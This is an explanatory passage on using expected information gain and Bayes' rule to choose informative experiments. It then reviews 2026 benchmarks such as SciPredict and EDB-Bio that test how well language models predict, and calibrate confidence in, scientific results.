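Predicting what an experiment would show if each explanation were true combines the skills of proposing follow-ups and naming alternative explanations. As in the NF-κB case, a follow-up is informative when the rival explanations predict different results. The agents that Reilly and colleagues tested interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, so it helps to be able to calculate how informative an experiment would be.

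### Expected information gain

In the invented yeast study, suppose the laboratory considers two explanations equally likely. Explanation 1 is that losing the gene slows growth, and slow growth protects the cells from heat. Explanation 2 is that losing the gene protects them in some way unrelated to growth. The laboratory has time for one test:

- **Test A:** put the gene back. The result is positive if the heat resistance disappears.
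- **Test B:** slow the growth of normal yeast and heat it. The result is positive if it survives as well as the altered strain.

The likelihood of a result under an explanation is the probability of getting that result if the explanation is true. Test A has a likelihood of 0.9 of being positive under explanation 1 and 0.8 under explanation 2, because both blame the missing gene. For test B the likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.2. Bayes' rule turns these into a new probability for explanation 1 after a positive result:

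P(1 | positive) = P(positive | 1) × P(1) / [P(positive | 1) × P(1) + P(positive | 2) × P(2)]

For test A this is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) = 0.53, barely more than the 0.5 the laboratory started with. For test B it is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82.

The laboratory has to choose before it knows the result, so it needs an average over both possible results. Entropy measures how uncertain it is at each point. If explanation 1 has probability p, the entropy is

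H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit when p = 0.5 and 0 when either explanation is certain. The expected information gain of a test is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. Test B has a 0.55 chance of a positive result, which would leave 0.68 bits of uncertainty, and a 0.45 chance of a negative one, which would leave 0.50 bits. The average is 0.60, so the expected gain is 0.40 bits.

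| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Probability of explanation 1 after a positive result | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Probability of explanation 1 after a negative result | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Expected information gain | 0.014 bits | 0.40 bits |

Test B is worth about 28 times as much as test A, but its result is much harder to predict. A prediction of a positive result would be right 85% of the time for test A and 55% of the time for test B.

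A wrong prediction can change which test a model chooses. Suppose a model has read that slow-growing yeast usually survives heat, so it puts the chance of a positive result in test B under explanation 2 at 0.85 instead of 0.2. It would calculate a gain of only 0.004 bits for test B and choose test A, even though it understood both explanations and applied the formula correctly.

The opposite mistake does more lasting damage. If the model estimates only a 0.1 chance that test A will be positive under explanation 2, the expected gain comes out at 0.53 bits and the model chooses that test. After the likely positive result, it will put the probability of explanation 1 at 0.90 when the evidence supports 0.53, and it may then plan further work around an untested conclusion.

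The calculation also depends on which explanations are included. The altered strain might have accidentally picked up a second mutation that protects it from heat, in which case putting the missing gene back would probably leave the resistance unchanged. If this third explanation is as likely as the other two, and under it test A has a 0.05 chance of being positive and test B a 0.2 chance, the expected gains become 0.49 bits for test A and 0.35 for test B. A model that left out the second mutation would choose the wrong test even if its predictions for the other two explanations were correct.

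### Predicting results in SciPredict

BrainBench showed that models could pick a real result over an altered one. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, in which a model reads how an experiment was done and predicts what happened. Specialists wrote 405 questions from studies that first appeared after 31 March 2025, in 33 fields of physics, chemistry and biology. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, 32% require a written answer and 28% require a number within a range the specialists set. The models had no web access.

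Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. Gemini 3 Pro did best with 25.3%. With 405 questions, the 95% interval for that score runs from about 21% to 29%, so the model's lead over the experts is small and uncertain. The expert score may also be too low. Sehwag and colleagues matched experts to questions by speciality, but their published list includes zoology as a speciality for both particle physics and optics.

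Guessing could account for a good part of the lower scores. The multiple-choice questions have three or four options, so if each had one correct option, a model that guessed on these and got every other question wrong would score 10% to 13% overall. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the same questions without the options, accuracy fell for nearly every family of models. This open format is closer to real use, because a scientist choosing an experiment has no list of possible results.

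Specialists had also noted background facts that would help with each prediction. Adding these facts to the question raised accuracy by 1.2 to 5.8 percentage points depending on the model, and by about 3 points on average. Every model answered correctly on more than 70% of the facts when asked about them directly, and most models made worse predictions when Sehwag and colleagues left those facts out. This suggests that the facts helped mainly for reasons other than filling gaps in the models' knowledge. Accuracy usually fell when models wrote their own background notes before answering.

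Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be working out which facts matter. The specialists knew the result when they chose the facts, so their selection may have revealed which ones mattered. Even with these facts, the models improved only slightly and still got most predictions wrong.

### Whether models knew when they were right

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often results occur, so about 70% of the results it gives a 70% chance should happen. Calibration matters for choosing experiments because expected information gain is calculated from these probabilities. If a model is uncertain about a test's result and gives similar likelihoods under every explanation, it will rate the test as uninformative and favour one whose result it can predict more confidently. A model will rate the same test highly if it makes confident but wrong predictions that differ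 between explanations.

Sehwag and colleagues asked models and experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, and their ratings of confidence and difficulty were no better at indicating when they were right.

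The experts were right on 80% of the answers they gave the top rating, but these can only have been a minority of their answers. Their overall accuracy was 20%, so if they got at least 5% right at every other rating, at most a fifth of their answers had the top one. For those answers, though, a laboratory could have relied on the prediction and skipped the experiment.

The models also did better on the questions the experts had rated as predictable. So the questions contained signs of how predictable the results were, but the models' own ratings did not reflect them.

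SciPredict requires one prediction per experiment, not one for each rival explanation. A model could predict the most likely result correctly and still be unable to predict the result if its favoured explanation were false. In the yeast example, a model that always answered "positive" would often be right about both tests but could not choose between them.

### Newer models and a different score

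The 15 models are now old, and Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard listed no others in April 2026. The best evidence on current models comes from *Science Prediction Universe*, which tested 12 of them in November, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. An agent has to rank a set of experiments by their measured results. In one task, the agent had to rank 13 chemical reactions by yield when they differed only in the base added. It had up to eight hours, a graphics processor and access to the web.

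A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. On 100 tasks from published studies, agents' average scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.48, and agents beat a threshold for chance on 34% to 52% of their tasks. These scores are not comparable with SciPredict's percentages. They are also lower than they would be on ordinary experiments, because the designers chose most of the tasks partly for difficulty, judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's performance in trials. The designers also avoided results that simply rose or fell with one setting, such as a concentration. They included 16 further tasks from unpublished experiments, which they did not select by model scores. On those, 12 of the 13 combinations of model and settings did significantly better than random, so recall of published results cannot explain all of the agents' success.

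GPT-6 Astra took almost five times as long at its highest effort setting as at its medium one, with no measurable improvement. When agents ran physical or chemical simulations and still did badly, they had typically calculated something that was easy to compute but did not determine the result. The agents' rankings also agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), so agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy here too.

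Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because repeating an experiment doesn't give exactly the same result. *TasteVal* (2026), in which models predict the scores of machine-learning experiments, estimated this error by running 24 experiments nine times each. Even a perfect forecaster would have missed by at least a fifth of the typical change from one experiment to the next. SciPredict's number ranges allow for some variation, but without repeated experiments nobody can tell how far below 100% the best possible score is.

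### Labwork Bench

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) introduces Labwork Bench, a test that is closer to daily laboratory work. It measures whether a model can link changes in a protocol to their outcomes, for purposes such as troubleshooting and optimisation. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in the life sciences, scored 63.2%, against 55.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes the data as proprietary "and thus uncontaminated".

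The public description is only a few sentences long and doesn't include how the test is scored, so it supports very few conclusions. If the model only has to say whether a change raised or lowered the yield, guessing would score 50%, and GPT-5.5's 55.8% is little better. If it has to describe the outcome in its own words, 55.8% could be impressive.

The description also omits the number of tasks. If the tasks were independent and the two models' errors were unrelated, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 7 percentage points with 100 tasks, nearly as large as the 7.4-point gap. With 1,000 tasks it would be about 2 points, and the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance.

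The skill being tested is ambiguous. To "link" a change to an outcome could mean predicting what the change will do, which is the skill needed to calculate expected information gain. It could also mean working backwards from a failed experiment to the change that caused the failure, which is closer to finding an alternative explanation. Keeping the data private protects against recall of published answers, but the card does not report whether the extra training data resembled the test's protocols, so the improvement might come from familiarity with one kind of record.

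### Whether an explanation improves the prediction

A model may state a good explanation and then fail to use it when predicting a result. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Credit* on machine-learning experiments, whose outcomes they could check automatically. In one set of 72 cases, a model forecast how a planned change would affect a program that predicts the toxicity of chemicals. It made each forecast with a description of the experiment alone, with an explanation a model had written for that case, and with an explanation taken from another case.

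The average error was about 0.020 every time, on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. But two forecasts of the same outcome differed by 64% less when the model had the matching explanation, and by 59% less when it had the borrowed one. A user who took agreement between forecasts as a sign of reliability would have put more trust in those made with an explanation, although they were no more accurate.

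The borrowed explanations were a weak comparison, because each came from a nearly identical experiment with the same planned change and might have fitted almost as well. Ning and colleagues also could not confirm a gain over giving no explanation, a comparison that avoids this problem. In a separate check, they wrote out a known mechanism themselves, and the forecasting model's average error fell by 2.6 percentage points. The model could therefore use a correct explanation, which suggests that the model-written explanations contained little useful information. These results come from computational experiments with one family of models, DeepSeek V4, so they may not hold for laboratory work.

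### Judging biological hypotheses in EDB-Bio

Researchers at the AI company Edison Scientific built a test of how models revise their beliefs as evidence arrives. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, call it EDB-Bio. A model reads a hypothesis and up to 16 results from related experiments, then gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. The experiment that tested the hypothesis directly is hidden, and its result supplies the answer:

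| Source of data | Hypothesis | Counts as true if |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer cells treated with drugs | A drug raises (or lowers) the activity of a gene in one type of cell | The change is significant, large enough and in the stated direction |
| Cancer cells with genes disabled | One type of cell depends on a gene | Disabling the gene harms growth by more than a set amount |
| Studies of human genetic variants | A variant shifts a trait in a stated direction | The association is in that direction and p is below 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

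This gives a clear answer key, but "not true" often means only that the hidden experiment was inconclusive. The experiment was inconclusive for about two-thirds of the drug hypotheses marked "not true" and 85% of those in the other two groups. A model that gave such a hypothesis a moderate probability might have been right about the biology.

Igoe and colleagues scored the probabilities in three ways. One was the Brier score, the measure of squared error that Kanke also used. For calibration error, they drew a smooth curve of how often hypotheses were true at each stated probability, and took the average gap between the curve and the stated values. The third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Half the hypotheses were true, so a forecaster that always answered 50% would score as in the first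 row:

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.66 |
| Ibis0, stating a probability | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.77 |
| Ibis0, as a classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.82 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could tell more likely hypotheses from less likely ones, but the probabilities they gave were usually too low, and so far off that always answering 50% would have scored better.

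The low probabilities may have been reasonable. In the original data, only about 9% of the drug measurements were significant, and about 10% of the gene measurements showed that cells depended on the gene. Igoe and colleagues raised the share of true hypotheses to half. Evidence that justifies a probability of 90% when half of all hypotheses are true justifies only 50% when a tenth are true. A model that expected the usual, lower proportion would therefore look underconfident on this test. Opus 5's results fit this explanation. It scored 0.338 on drugs and 0.292 on disabled genes, but 0.202 on genetic variants, where the source catalogue consists mostly of significant findings.

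This probably isn't the whole explanation. When Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50%, calibration improved only modestly and the models became worse at ranking the hypotheses. The models also tended to change their probabilities by more than the new results justified, though random variation between a model's answers makes this tendency look stronger than it is.

Igoe and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-30B, a small open model, on 96,000 similar questions and called them Ibis0. One states a probability in words and was rewarded more the closer that probability was to the outcome. The other, a classifier, outputs a number directly. Both became better calibrated than the frontier models and ranked the hypotheses better.

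To see what the models had learned, they trained classifiers on two of the three kinds of data and tested them on the third. These classifiers kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. The models had not learned a general skill of judging biological evidence, only how high their probabilities should generally be, which carried over because half the hypotheses in every group were true.

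Some test answers, including 53% of those about genetic variants, had also appeared as evidence in the training questions. Removing these questions barely changed the average scores.

### Letting the model choose the experiment

Igoe and colleagues then had models choose which of 16 experiments to reveal first. Some models simply named the one that they expected to be most informative. For comparison, Igoe and colleagues calculated the expected information gain of each experiment in three steps:

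1. A second trained model imagines one result that supports the claim the experiment tests and one that does not.
2. The Ibis0 classifier estimates how likely each kind of result is, and how far each would change the probability of the main hypothesis.
3. A program combines these estimates into an expected gain and picks the experiment with the highest.

The experiments chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits on average. Experiments that models named directly yielded at most 0.062 bits, and random choices yielded 0.023. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when it named an experiment directly, so better probabilities helped only when a program did the calculation.

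The comparison is biased towards the calculated choices, because the Ibis0 classifier both guided them and measured how much information every choice had yielded. If Ibis0 overrates an experiment, the calculated method would tend to choose it, and Ibis0 would then score it too highly. The calculated method moved belief towards the correct answer only slightly faster than Opus 5 did, and the two tied for information gained on the drug data. Measuring every choice with a model that had not helped to make any of them would show how much of the advantage is real.
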